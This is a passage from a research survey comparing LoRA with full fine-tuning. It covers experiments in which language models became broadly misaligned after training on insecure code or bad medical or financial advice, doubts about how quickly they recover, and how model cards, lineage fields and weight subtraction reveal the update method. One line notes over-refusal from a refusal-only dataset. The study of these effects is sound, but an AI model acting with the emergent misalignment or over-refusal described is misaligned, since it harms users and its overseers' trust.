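| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.00001 | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.000003 | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.00001 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.00003 | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Full | 0.000003 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Full | 0.00001 | 0.9% | 1.6% |
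| Full | 0.00002 | 0.1% | 1.1% |

Two comparisons in the table use exactly the usual tenfold ratio of learning rates, with LoRA at 0.00003 and full fine-tuning at 0.000003. The rank-1 adapter was much more misaligned than the fully tuned model, but the rank-64 adapter scored slightly lower than the fully tuned model on both measures of misalignment. Much of the apparent difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning may therefore be due to the adapter's rank.

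For rank 32, the closest available comparison uses a LoRA learning rate nearly seven times that of full fine-tuning. In this control, which used the same training program for both methods, LoRA at 0.00002 gave 3.5% misaligned answers and full fine-tuning at 0.000003 gave 0.8%, at about the same training loss. LoRA's misalignment rate is therefore still higher with a fairer choice of learning rates, but by a factor of between four and five rather than ten. The gap may be even smaller among prose answers. The obvious missing experiment is full fine-tuning at 0.000001, the learning rate that would usually be paired with the main LoRA run.

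Results in *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) suggest the mismatch could matter. Loos and Eberle trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 to answer in German, using a similar LoRA recipe with the same rank and scaling. Full fine-tuning affected the model's internal workings in much the same way as LoRA at about eight times the learning rate. By that measure, Drake and Eberstadt's main full fine-tuning run was equivalent to LoRA at about 0.00015, five times the highest rate they tried. The equivalence may not carry over exactly, because it comes from one harmless behaviour on a smaller model.

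A poorly chosen learning rate can also make results less repeatable. When Alderete and colleagues chose a better rate for their LoRA safety classifiers, the standard deviation between runs fell from 1.99 to 0.65 percentage points. Unstable settings might also explain why one of Drake and Eberstadt's five LoRA runs on insecure code stayed aligned, but they did not repeat all five at another rate to check.

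### Other models and other data

The effect on insecure code also depends on the model. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights at the same range of ranks, misaligned answers stayed at about 2% or below, and low ranks were no worse than high ones. The 27-billion-weight Gemma 2 learned to write more insecure code under LoRA, but its misaligned answers rose only from 0.5% to 1.7%, which could be due to chance. The comparison between update methods has no replication outside the Qwen2.5 family. Within that family, a single run on the programming version of the 32B model gave a result in the same direction.

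Earlier work had found emergent misalignment after full fine-tuning. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Edward Turner and colleagues produced it in 2025 by fully fine-tuning models of up to 14 billion weights on bad medical advice. In 2026, Anna Soligo and colleagues also produced it in a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 and a 12-billion-weight Gemma 3, again using openly harmful text. They argue that general misbehaviour fits the training data more easily than misbehaviour confined to one subject. These results agree with the medical results from Qwen2.5-32B. None of these earlier experiments tested full fine-tuning on insecure code, where the two methods differed.

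GPT-4o may be a counterexample, since it became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. But OpenAI researchers who studied this in 2025 did not report whether the training changed all the weights or used a low-rank method. The result conflicts with the Qwen result, where the effect was almost absent, only if GPT-4o was fully fine-tuned.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) suggests another reason why medical advice spreads misalignment more than code does. The study trained LoRA adapters on harmful examples from three subjects and four tasks, such as giving advice and summarising a text. Misalignment spread more readily to a different subject than to a different task. Several of the eight standard test questions invite advice, so training on bad medical advice is closer to the test than training on code. This could explain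 why the two datasets gave such different rates of misalignment, but not why LoRA and full fine-tuning differed on the same code.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious doubt about how easily models recover. The team trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice, using LoRA at ranks 1 and 32. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to restore alignment, and the model then resisted a second round of risky training. The team later noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the realigned model could become misaligned again. Turner and colleagues had linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the adapter's weights, but the team found that this turn did not reliably occur when misalignment began.

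Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment, but their results cast doubt on reports of quick recovery unless the safe and harmful answers were of similar length. Those reports include the finding by Askin and colleagues that safe examples of almost any task restored alignment. Drake and Eberstadt's main comparison is less vulnerable to this problem. Both update methods used the same examples, so a difference in length between datasets can't by itself explain why one method produced more misalignment.

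### What LoRA-built test models can show

Researchers often deliberately create small misaligned models, called model organisms, to study how misalignment arises and to test defences. Most are trained with LoRA. Researchers can use such a model to show that a dataset can produce broad misalignment, and for openly harmful advice the result seems to carry over to full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt found broad misalignment with both methods at 32 billion weights. Loos and Eberle found misalignment rates of 5–8% in fully tuned Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion weights, and 7.2% in a LoRA version of the Qwen model trained on bad medical advice.

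Some of the internal mechanism behind misalignment may also be the same in LoRA and full fine-tuning. As a model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results that it uses to generate the answer. Loos and Eberle replaced the tuned model's stored results for the prompt with those of the original model. Misaligned answers fell to zero in the LoRA models and to at most 2% in the fully tuned ones, so in both cases the misbehaviour depended mostly on how the tuned model had processed the prompt.

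For simpler behaviours, such as answering in German or refusing everything, the same replacement removed most of the behaviour from LoRA models but left it largely in place in fully tuned models. This difference may come from the learning rate rather than the method itself. LoRA models trained to answer in German also kept the behaviour at higher learning rates, and the two methods followed nearly the same curve after Loos and Eberle adjusted for the eightfold difference in rates.

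The rate of misbehavior in a LoRA model doesn't reliably predict the rate in a fully fine-tuned one, especially when the harm in the training data is hidden. For Qwen2.5-32B trained on insecure code, results from a rank-1 adapter would have greatly overstated the risk from full fine-tuning, while those from a rank-64 adapter would have been much closer. Reassuring results from smaller models are also unreliable. LoRA tests on the 7- and 14-billion-weight Qwen models would have missed the misalignment that appeared with LoRA at 32 billion.

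Defences need testing on the kind of model they are meant to protect. Suppressing the persona direction helped a LoRA model trained on insecure code, while pushing against it worsened a fully tuned model trained on medical advice. Those experiments differed in the data, the update method and the intervention, so they don't show which difference caused the opposite results. A developer who plans to release a fully tuned model would have to repeat the test on that model, or at least on a smaller one trained with the same method and data.

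## What model cards and datasheets ask about training

Someone choosing a checkpoint can look for its update method in the model card, which describes the model, or in the datasheet, which describes a dataset used to train it. Researchers proposed both in 2018. Neither proposal includes a question about which weights training changed, nor does the standard Hugging Face template. Developers can still add this information because all three formats allow free text.

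### The original model card

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a one- to two-page record for every released model. Their main concern was fairness. Face recognition systems had made far more mistakes on some groups of people than on others, and customers got little warning of this from the documentation. Most of the card therefore covers how well a model works and for which people. It has nine parts: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions that may affect performance), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

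Only two of the nine sections of a model card directly cover how the developer made the model. The model details section has a single line for "training algorithms, parameters, fairness constraints or other applied approaches, and features". Mitchell and colleagues explain each of the other items in that section, including the date, version and licence, but not this one. "Parameters" could mean settings such as the learning rate, or the number of weights.

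"Model Cards for Model Reporting" says a model card should ideally describe the training data in as much detail as the evaluation data. When the training data are proprietary, it asks only for basics such as how the data are distributed across groups. It also says developers need not "reveal proprietary training techniques".

An example card in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" shows how little detail about training was considered enough. It describes a smile detector that its developers pretrained to recognise faces and then fine-tuned with a standard classification loss. The card lists only one training dataset and doesn't link it to either stage. It also omits whether fine-tuning changed the whole network or only the last few layers.

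This level of detail was reasonable in 2018, three years before LoRA, but it is much too little for a model like Olmo 3 Think. A developer could fill in the training line with "SFT, DPO, RLVR", list the datasets in any order, and satisfy the proposal. Ai2's card goes further by matching each dataset to its stage.

### Datasheets for refusals and preferences

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) takes its idea from electronics, where even a simple component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and recommended uses. It contains about 50 questions in seven groups. The table shows what full answers might contain for two kinds of alignment data.

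| Group of questions | Refusal dataset | Preference dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who made it, and which harms it should cover | Who made it, and what a "better" answer means |
| Composition | How many requests are harmful, and whether any are harmless | What each pair contains, and how it marks the preferred answer |
| Collection process | Whether people or a model wrote the requests and refusals | Which models wrote the answers, and who compared them |
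| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Which examples the creators removed | Whether they kept the original judgements |
| Uses | Whether training on it alone is unwise | Which behaviours it doesn't cover |
| Distribution | Licence and other restrictions | Licence and other restrictions |
| Maintenance | Whether new jailbreaks will follow | Whether anyone will correct wrong labels |

A good datasheet could prevent mistakes. For DirectRefusal, the answers about composition would show that the dataset has no harmless requests. The creators could also warn about over-refusal when answering the question about whether anything in the dataset's composition might affect future uses.

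The questions on labelling are weaker. Creators have to describe any labelling and say who helped collect the data and how much those people were paid, but no question covers the instructions labellers received or how often they agreed with one another. Mitchell and colleagues had expected dataset documentation to include both.

The instructions given to labellers strongly affect preference data. Suppose labellers see two replies to a question about picking locks, one a refusal and the other an explanation. They may pick the refusal if told to choose the safer reply, and the explanation if told to choose the more helpful one. The two resulting datasets could train opposite behaviour even if the prompts, replies and labellers were identical. When a language model does the labelling, its prompt takes the place of the instructions. Dataset creators could include that prompt under the question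 about collection procedures, but nothing specifically requires them to.

Gebru and colleagues expected people to adapt the questions to their field. For language data, they mention a suggestion to record the labellers' native language or socioeconomic status. A question about instructions would fit equally well.

### Why the two documents don't connect

A datasheet describes a dataset, which may exist before any model has trained on it and may later be used to train hundreds of models. Its questions about uses cover tasks and any list of papers or systems that have used the data, but not training stages. Gebru and colleagues state that datasheets are not meant for tracking provenance or versions. A model card describes the finished model, so its training data section can list every dataset without linking any of them to a training stage.

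If a model card names one preference dataset and describes the training as "SFT and DPO", a reader can't tell whether the developer used the preferred answers for SFT, the full pairs for DPO, or both. Even a perfect datasheet for the dataset wouldn't settle this, because the people who wrote it may not know the model exists. The reader would need a record of which data each training stage used.

Datasheets are still worth having. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations require a datasheet before adding any training dataset to their registries. It treats the datasheet as the place to explain decisions about the data, so that the next user doesn't have to infer them from a separate lineage graph.

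### The templates people fill in

McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues (2021) turned these proposals into forms in *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models*. Their Hugging Face template, which is for datasets, has separate fields for the annotators and the annotation process, so creators have an obvious place to put labelling instructions.

They also wrote templates for GEM, a benchmark for systems that generate text. The model template draws on a checklist for reproducing experiments and covers training in much more detail than the original model card. It has fields for the training algorithm, optimizer, learning rate, number of steps and datasets. Developers also describe any search for good settings, including the range they tried and the number of trials. Details of this search would help anyone comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning, but the template has no field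 for the update method.

The current form requires less. In Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template*, the fields for the base model and the training procedure are optional, and one or two sentences are enough for the training data. Unfilled cards also have a heading for training hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, but the only ready-made line under it is "Training regime".

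That phrase refers to numerical precision, though it could be read as covering the update method. In a GitHub discussion of the field, the examples were number formats such as fp32 and bf16, and one participant wondered whether the optimizer belonged there too. Precision is useful to know, and before cards recorded it consistently, forum users compiled a *Model pre-training precision database* by hand from papers and, in one case, information from a model's creator. But an entry such as "bf16 mixed precision" could describe either full fine-tuning or LoRA.

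| Template | Base model | Procedure | Hyperparameters | Precision | Update method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | No field | "Training algorithms" | "Parameters" | No field | No field |
| GEM model card | No field | Training algorithm | Settings and search | No field | No field |
| Hugging Face, current | Optional | Optional | A heading | "Training regime" | No field |

Developers can also put the base model and the datasets in a machine-readable header. Hugging Face's guide *Model Cards* describes the datasets entry as a simple list so, like the original training data part, it shows which datasets the developer used but not when.

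Researchers who write their own questions also tend not to ask which weights changed. The 20 model card questions in *Unlocking Model Insights* (Singh, Lodwal and colleagues, 2023) cover the learning rate, optimizer, pretraining objective and loss function, but not this.

Free Law Project's *Model Card Template* comes closer. The nonprofit, which works on legal data, asks its staff for the exact base checkpoint, for the data, volume and objective of any continued pretraining, and for a description of the fine-tuning approach. "LoRA, rank 16, all layers" would fit in that last field. The template was written for tools such as case summarisers, which usually start from someone else's model, so it makes sense that it focuses more on what the organisation changed.

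### What developers write

A template helps only if developers fill it in. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022) checked 132 documents against 22 yes-or-no questions based on the original model card proposal. The sample included 50 model cards from Hugging Face, 24 from GitHub and 28 from companies, plus 30 GitHub documents that weren't presented as model cards. Fewer than half of the documents explained the training process. Only four of the 22 items appeared in more than half: the model's type, its date or version, its intended uses and the kind of input it was built for.

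The most downloaded models on Hugging Face had no better documentation than the rest of the sample. The raters generally did not follow links, which lowered some scores because 45 documents pointed to an academic paper without summarising it. The raters did, though, accept a vague sentence as enough to mark a question "yes".

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed all 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face as of October 2022. Of these, 74.3% had a section on training, compared with 17.4% for limitations and 15.4% for evaluation. But only 39.5% of the training sections discussed hyperparameters, 32.7% discussed training data, and 25.1% described the steps needed to repeat the training, so only about 19% of all cards described the procedure. These figures are now mostly of historical interest, because they predate the boom in chatbots and adapters.

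Hyperparameters alone rarely identify the method. One Hugging Face card, which still has the template's placeholder title "Model Card for Model ID", lists a learning rate of 0.00005, a total batch size of 16, the Adam optimizer, ten passes through the data and mixed precision. Either LoRA or full fine-tuning could have used these settings.

Headings are inconsistent as well. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in a sample of 100 Hugging Face cards, including 38 for training. It grouped the contents into 11 recurring categories, none of which was the training method. More than 90% of cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. The paper's scoring scheme for documentation gives 13 points out of 100 for the training data and its processing, but none specifically for the objective, the stages or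 the update method. A developer could therefore score well without explaining how training changed the weights.

More recent audits find that model cards are common but often lack detail. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) found cards for 993 of the 1,000 most popular models on Hugging Face, but only 231 of the 926 cards in English had at least 1,000 words of description. Cards for fine-tuned models and adapters often extend the base model's card, and some don't clearly name the base model. A reader could easily mistake a description of the original training for one of the later stage.

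Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, examined about 97,500 AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of a model's components generated from its repository. The lists contained every required structural field but limited information specific to AI, such as datasets and limitations. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier audit of 159,000 models in which only 14% disclosed their training datasets.

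None of these audits counted the cards that identify the update method. The closest figure is that about 19% of cards from 2022 described a training procedure, and many of those descriptions may not have mentioned which weights changed. The audits therefore don't show how often a reader of a current card could tell LoRA from full fine-tuning.

### The case for short cards

There are good reasons to keep cards short. Mitchell and colleagues intended them for policymakers and people affected by a model as well as for engineers, and most of these readers don't need to know an adapter's rank. When Hugging Face showed users several formats, the users found a short card for a small language model concise, complete and readable. Most found a richer, interactive card overwhelming. But they also said that training data and procedure were among the information they most wanted.

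Writing model cards also takes work. An experienced Hugging Face employee needed about 40 minutes for each of the 42 detailed cards that Liang and colleagues added to popular models. The site's guide assumes that up to three roles are involved, with a developer describing the training procedure and someone else describing the social risks. McMillan-Major and colleagues worry that strict requirements could make it harder for inexperienced or poorly funded researchers to publish their work. Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet could expose its creators to legal risk or reveal proprietary information.

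*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that cards already favour development details over the information later users need, such as evaluations and limitations. Adding more training detail could make that imbalance worse.

These are strong arguments against putting a full training log in every card, but they give little reason to omit the update method. "Refusal SFT: LoRA, rank 1, MLP layers, merged" fits on one line and helps later users judge the likely safety tax. A company may want to keep its data mixture secret, but disclosing that it trained an adapter reveals much less.

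Software can reduce the work, within limits. Toma and colleagues had a language model write cards for 48 models from their repositories and associated papers, and 26 of the cards were entirely correct. The papers were the most useful source. The system did not read the weights, so it could report the update method only if a developer had already recorded it. Bhat and colleagues recommend writing documentation during development, and built a tool that prompts data scientists to fill in a card as they work. The update method is easy to record then, because the developer has just chosen it.

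## Tracing a checkpoint back to its base model

Hugging Face has machine-readable fields for a model's lineage, but they depend on what the uploader fills in. An unmerged adapter comes with a file that gives its rank and target modules. A merged model doesn't include that file, and none of the lineage fields distinguishes a merged LoRA model from a fully fine-tuned one. Someone with the right base weights can often tell the two apart by subtracting those weights from the model's.

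### The lineage fields

The header of a Hugging Face model card can include two fields about lineage. The first, `base_model`, holds the name of one or more models on the site. The second, `base_model_relation`, can be `finetune`, `adapter`, `merge` or `quantized`. The site infers the relation if the uploader doesn't set it.

A LoRA adapter in its own repository counts as an `adapter`. After the adapter is merged into the base model, the closest value is `finetune`, which also covers full fine-tuning. The value `merge` doesn't apply because it means a combination of two or more models.

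*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) points out that the `base_model` field is optional and that nobody verifies it. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) found that more than 60% of models on the site had no information about their heritage. The field also names a repository but not a version, so if the owner later replaces the weights, a reader can't tell from the field which version the developer started from.

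### The adapter configuration file

PEFT, Hugging Face's software for training adapters, saves a file called `adapter_config.json` next to the adapter's weights. Hugging Face's *PEFT configurations and models* has an example for OPT-350M, a small language model. These are its main entries:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `base_model_name_or_path` | `facebook/opt-350m` | Base model |
| `revision` | `null` | Version of the base model, if given |
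| `peft_type` | `LORA` | Update method |
| `r` | 16 | Rank |
| `lora_alpha` | 32 | Scaling factor $\alpha$ |
| `target_modules` | `q_proj`, `v_proj` | Query and value matrices |
| `modules_to_save` | `null` | Any other parts trained in full |

The file gives enough detail to calculate the adapter's size. OPT-350M has 24 layers, and its query and value matrices are 1,024 by 1,024, so the adapter has $24 \times 2 \times 16 \times (1{,}024 + 1{,}024) = 1{,}572{,}864$ weights, about 0.47% of the total.

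The base model's name is probably more reliable here than in the card because, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the loading program reads this entry to fetch the base model. But the entry can also point to a folder on the developer's computer, which doesn't help anyone else.

Some files are less complete. Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* recommends including the rank and the base model, but requires only the method and the target modules. Even a full configuration has no entry for the training data, the learning rate or the objective, so an adapter trained with SFT and one trained with DPO could have identical configuration files.

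### One adapter through merging and quantization

Suppose a developer publishes the OPT adapter and then a merged version, and someone else publishes a four-bit copy of the merged version. The table shows where a reader could find each fact.

| Fact | Adapter | Merged model | Four-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original base model | Configuration file | Card, if filled in | Card of the merged model |
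| Use of LoRA | Configuration file | Card text, or subtraction | Card text, or perhaps subtraction |
| Rank and target modules | Configuration file | Card text, or subtraction | Card text, or perhaps subtraction |
| Scaling factor | Configuration file | Card text only | Card text only |
| Data and objective | Card text only | Card text only | Card text only |

Hugging Face warns that its software can't separate an adapter from the base model after merging them. Subtracting the base weights from the merged weights recovers the product $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, but not the scaling factor $\frac{\alpha}{r}$, because doubling $\alpha$ and halving $B$ would give the same merged weights.

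Hugging Face suggests putting quantized copies in a separate repository that links back through `base_model`. The four-bit copy then names the merged model as its base, so a reader has to follow two links to reach OPT-350M. If the developer has deleted the merged model, the reader can't follow the second link. Rounding the weights to four bits also blurs the small differences that a reader would look for by subtracting the base model's weights.

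Companies that track software components may use a bill of materials instead. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, both cover AI models. SPDX 3.0 has fields for hyperparameters and a free-text description of training, and can link a model to its training datasets. CycloneDX 1.6 can list a model's ancestors, its datasets and its general learning approach, such as supervised or reinforcement learning. Neither has a dedicated field for the update method, though "LoRA, rank 16" would fit among the SPDX hyperparameters. Programs that generate the bill from a repository, like those Erfan and colleagues examined, can't add a method that the repository doesn't mention.

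### How the record changes from parent to child

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, August 2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, about 67% of which had a model card. It uses the recorded relations between models to draw family trees, some of them nearly 40 generations deep. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Five of its 18 direct children were fine-tunes and the rest were quantized copies.

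Models in the same family had more similar metadata than randomly paired models. But two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, because developers tend to change the same things. A program that guessed a model's parent by finding the most similar metadata could therefore easily pick a sibling instead.

Across about 320,000 parent–child links, the licence changed in 15% of cases, usually from restrictive to permissive. Some of these changes matter legally. Gemma's licence requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the original terms, yet its descendants often carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lacks Gemma's restrictions on use.

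Documentation also tends to become less detailed from parent to child, even though later models have a longer history to explain. A parent's card was about twice as long as its child's on average, and about 30% of derived models had cards with wording that indicates automatic generation. Laufer and colleagues could count only the relations that uploaders had recorded, so the trees leave out models with no stated parent.

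The text of a model card can sometimes fill in a missing base-model field. In November 2026, Podstawski's *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* tested this on 2,055 models with known bases, 94% of them fine-tunes. The metadata header was absent, so a simple program extracted model names from the rest of each card and ranked them in order of appearance. The list included the right base in 54.3% of cases, and when it did, that base nearly always came first.

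A more elaborate method that learned from the network of links between models, datasets and users ranked the correct base model first in 44% of cases. The two methods often succeeded on different models, so combining them worked much better than using either alone. But all the test models had a recorded base, and model cards may be less informative for models without one.

### Subtracting the base weights

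A direct check is to subtract the base weights from the released ones. One merged adapter of rank $r$ leaves a difference of rank at most $r$ in each matrix. Merging two rank-16 adapters in sequence gives a difference of rank at most 32. A single rank-32 adapter could produce the same result, so the number of training stages can't be determined from this test.

Full fine-tuning usually produces weight differences of much higher rank than low-rank adaptation does. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) reports that in the chat versions of Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B, nearly all the weight differences from their base models were full rank or very close to it. The exception was Gemma's token embedding, the matrix that turns each token into a list of numbers.

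Storing a number in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can change it by up to 0.4%. Because this rounding adds tiny singular values, researchers count only the large ones. Horwitz and colleagues count those above a threshold, and *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) describes looking for a sharp drop between one singular value and the next.

The sharp drop matters because full fine-tuning can also concentrate its update in a few directions. *Behemoth* (2026) used a small model whose matrices had a full rank of 256. When full fine-tuning made a single edit to what the model had learned, fewer than 40 directions captured 95% of the change. The evidence for LoRA is stronger if the singular values suddenly fall to the level of rounding error after the same number of values, such as 16, in every changed matrix.

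Unchanged weights are another clue. In a reinforcement learning comparison in *What Broke & Why* (2026), LoRA left the embedding, output and normalization weights identical to the base model's, while full fine-tuning changed all of them. This clue isn't conclusive either, because a developer can train an embedding alongside an adapter, or freeze it during otherwise full training.

Given several LoRA models that share a base model, one can estimate their ranks without having the base. Subtracting one model's weights from another's cancels the base weights and leaves a difference whose rank is at most the sum of the two LoRA ranks, $r_1 + r_2$. If three such models have pairwise differences of rank 24, 40 and 48, the smallest LoRA ranks that fit are 8, 16 and 32. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* reports that this approach found the correct ranks in every test.

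### What can spoil the test

Subtracting the wrong base model from a checkpoint gives the adapter's change plus the difference between the two bases. If a developer trained an adapter on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and a reader subtracts the pretrained Llama 3.1 70B, the result also includes all the weight changes from Meta's post-training and will probably look like full fine-tuning.

After Reflection 70B's developer promoted it as a breakthrough in 2024, people began comparing its weights with those of other models to identify its base. In the forum discussion *Weight diff visualization*, one user compared the first ten layers of a Reflection release with Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. The user concluded that the release did seem to be a LoRA trained on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, as its model card stated, and attributed tiny differences in the normalization weights to conversion between number formats.

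A full fine-tuning stage before or after the adapter also hides the low-rank change by adding a full-rank one. Comparing the checkpoints from before and after each stage avoids this problem. Ai2 published these checkpoints for Olmo 3 Think, so a reader could test its SFT, DPO and RL stages separately even though the model card doesn't give the update method.

Quantization adds an error to nearly every weight, and this error can be larger than the change from fine-tuning. Bin Adil and Aamir measured a cosine similarity of 0.998 between Mistral 7B and a four-bit copy. For two sets of weights with the same norm, a cosine similarity of $c$ means a relative difference of $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$, or about 6% here. The fine-tuned Nous-Hermes model, which their program misclassified as a quantized copy, had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with its parent, Llama 2 7B, a difference of only 2%.

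An adapter can still be detectable when the rounding error is larger than the adapter's own change, because the error spreads over thousands of directions. If the errors behave like random noise in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a total error of 6% of the matrix's overall size has a largest singular value of about $2 \times 0.06/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.2% of that size. A rank-16 adapter that changes the matrix by 2%, spread evenly, has singular values of $0.02/\sqrt{16}$, or 0.5%, so all 16 would be visible above the noise. At rank 256, they would be about 0.13% each, too small to distinguish from the noise. Real adapters are less even, so the noise would hide some of their weaker directions at low ranks too.

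### Recovering a family tree

Subtraction requires a candidate base model, and Horwitz and colleagues developed a way to find one in a large collection. Their method first groups models with similar weights into families and measures the distance between every pair within a family. For LoRA models, the distance is the rank of the difference between their weights. The method then estimates which model in each pair came first from the number of extreme values in the weights, which tends to rise during pretraining and fall during fine-tuning. Finally, it finds the tree that connects the family with the shortest total distance, while penalizing links that contradict the estimated order.

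The team tested this on families of image models. It recovered every link when the models used LoRA at various ranks, and 94% of links when they used full fine-tuning. In families that mixed the two methods, accuracy was 90%. When the team ignored the low-rank structure and used ordinary distance on the same LoRA models, accuracy fell from 100% to 78%. Knowing the update method therefore makes it easier to recover the lineage, and vice versa.

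The program that Bin Adil and Aamir built is more practical for a single language model. It samples 100–300 MB of a 7-billion-weight model instead of downloading all 15 GB, and compares the sample with a database of known bases. It identified the right parent for all 13 models in the main test, with no false positives among 107 unrelated pairs. It can also estimate the proportions in a mixture of several models, but only if the user supplies the right list of possible parents. For Monarch-7B, whose creator combined three models in proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.37, 0.35 and 0.29.

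Similarity scores are hard to interpret without a comparison group. In 2025, an anonymous group argued that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, citing a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in their weights. Huawei denied it. People argued over the figure for days before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated models, which were typically 0.3 to 0.7. That range makes 0.927 suspicious.

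These methods can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, because the two needn't share any weights. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) made use of this limitation with a test that, on small networks and GPT-2, perfectly separated fine-tuned, LoRA-merged, pruned and quantized descendants from distilled and independently trained models. If a company offers a model only through a chat service, a tester has to rely on its replies. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test for this situation, and *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) offers a procedure that returns a set of related models at a chosen confidence level. Both test whether models are related, but not how a developer updated the weights.

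### What the weights reveal about data and objective

A clean low-rank difference points to LoRA but doesn't identify the training objective, since LoRA can be used with SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning. The weights contain some clues to the objective. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, trained the same mathematics model on the same data in three ways and measured how far the leading singular directions of each matrix had turned. DPO barely turned them. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, mainly affected the query matrices, while RAFT, which fine-tunes a model on its own highest-scoring answers, had more effect on the feed-forward layers.

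These patterns come from a single base model, and the amount of training data affects the same measure. On a scale where 1 means no turning, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.976 after SFT on a tenth of an instruction dataset and 0.889 after SFT on all of it. A reader who doesn't know how much data the developer used could mistake the effect of a longer run for the effect of a different objective.

Identifying the fine-tuning data is harder still. In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) trained 36 adapters for a small Qwen model on 18 datasets from five domains, such as medicine and code. A classifier then predicted each adapter's domain without having seen any other adapter trained on the same dataset. It was right 42% of the time using summary statistics of the weights, 61% using the model's internal activity and 64% using its answers to neutral prompts, compared with 20%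 for guessing.

The result for weights is uncertain, since the more cautious confidence interval includes 20%. The classifier was also sensitive to rank. After training on rank-16 adapters, it labelled all five rank-64 adapters as medical, although only one was. Using the answers worked better and gave the same predictions at every rank. Even so, a correct guess of "medical" wouldn't identify the dataset or show whether it contained refusals.

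## What developers disclose and what the law requires

Outsiders cannot subtract the base weights from a model that runs only on its developer's servers, so customers depend on what the developer publishes to learn how it was trained. Large developers publish little about their training stages and almost nothing about update methods. EU law requires many of them to describe their training to regulators on request, but it does not specifically require them to state whether a stage used full fine-tuning or LoRA. It also exempts nearly everyone who fine-tunes somebody else's model.

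### What the transparency index measures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each covering something a company could disclose about its main model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the three editions so far, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

The fall in the average score probably overstates how much companies have cut back on disclosure. For this edition, the team rewrote the indicators, made several of them harder to meet, and scored xAI and Midjourney for the first time. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 30% of the companies the team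 contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

Only three of the 100 indicators concern training methods. "Model stages" requires a company to disclose "all stages in the model development process". "Model objectives" requires it to give the learning objective of each stage it describes, or else to explain clearly what kind of change the stage made. "Code access" requires code that outsiders can use to train and run the model.

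"Model objectives" is worded as a choice, so a company can meet it by giving the objective alone, although "LoRA, rank 16, all layers" would be a natural way to characterise an update. A clear description of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning should earn both points even if it doesn't mention which weights changed. Training code would normally reveal the update method, but no indicator covers it directly.

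A separate indicator, "Model dependencies", covers the models from which a new one derives, including any teacher model used for distillation. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored no points on this indicator or the other three on basic model information.

Publishing the weights doesn't guarantee a high score either. Alibaba and DeepSeek both release their weights, but they scored 26 and 32. A developer can also describe its training well and still get a low total. DeepSeek's paper on R1, the model the index scored, sets out the training stages in order, with the data and objective of each. The individual indicators are more useful than the total for finding out how a company trained its model, because the total mostly reflects other things, such as energy use and usage policies.

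### What current system cards contain

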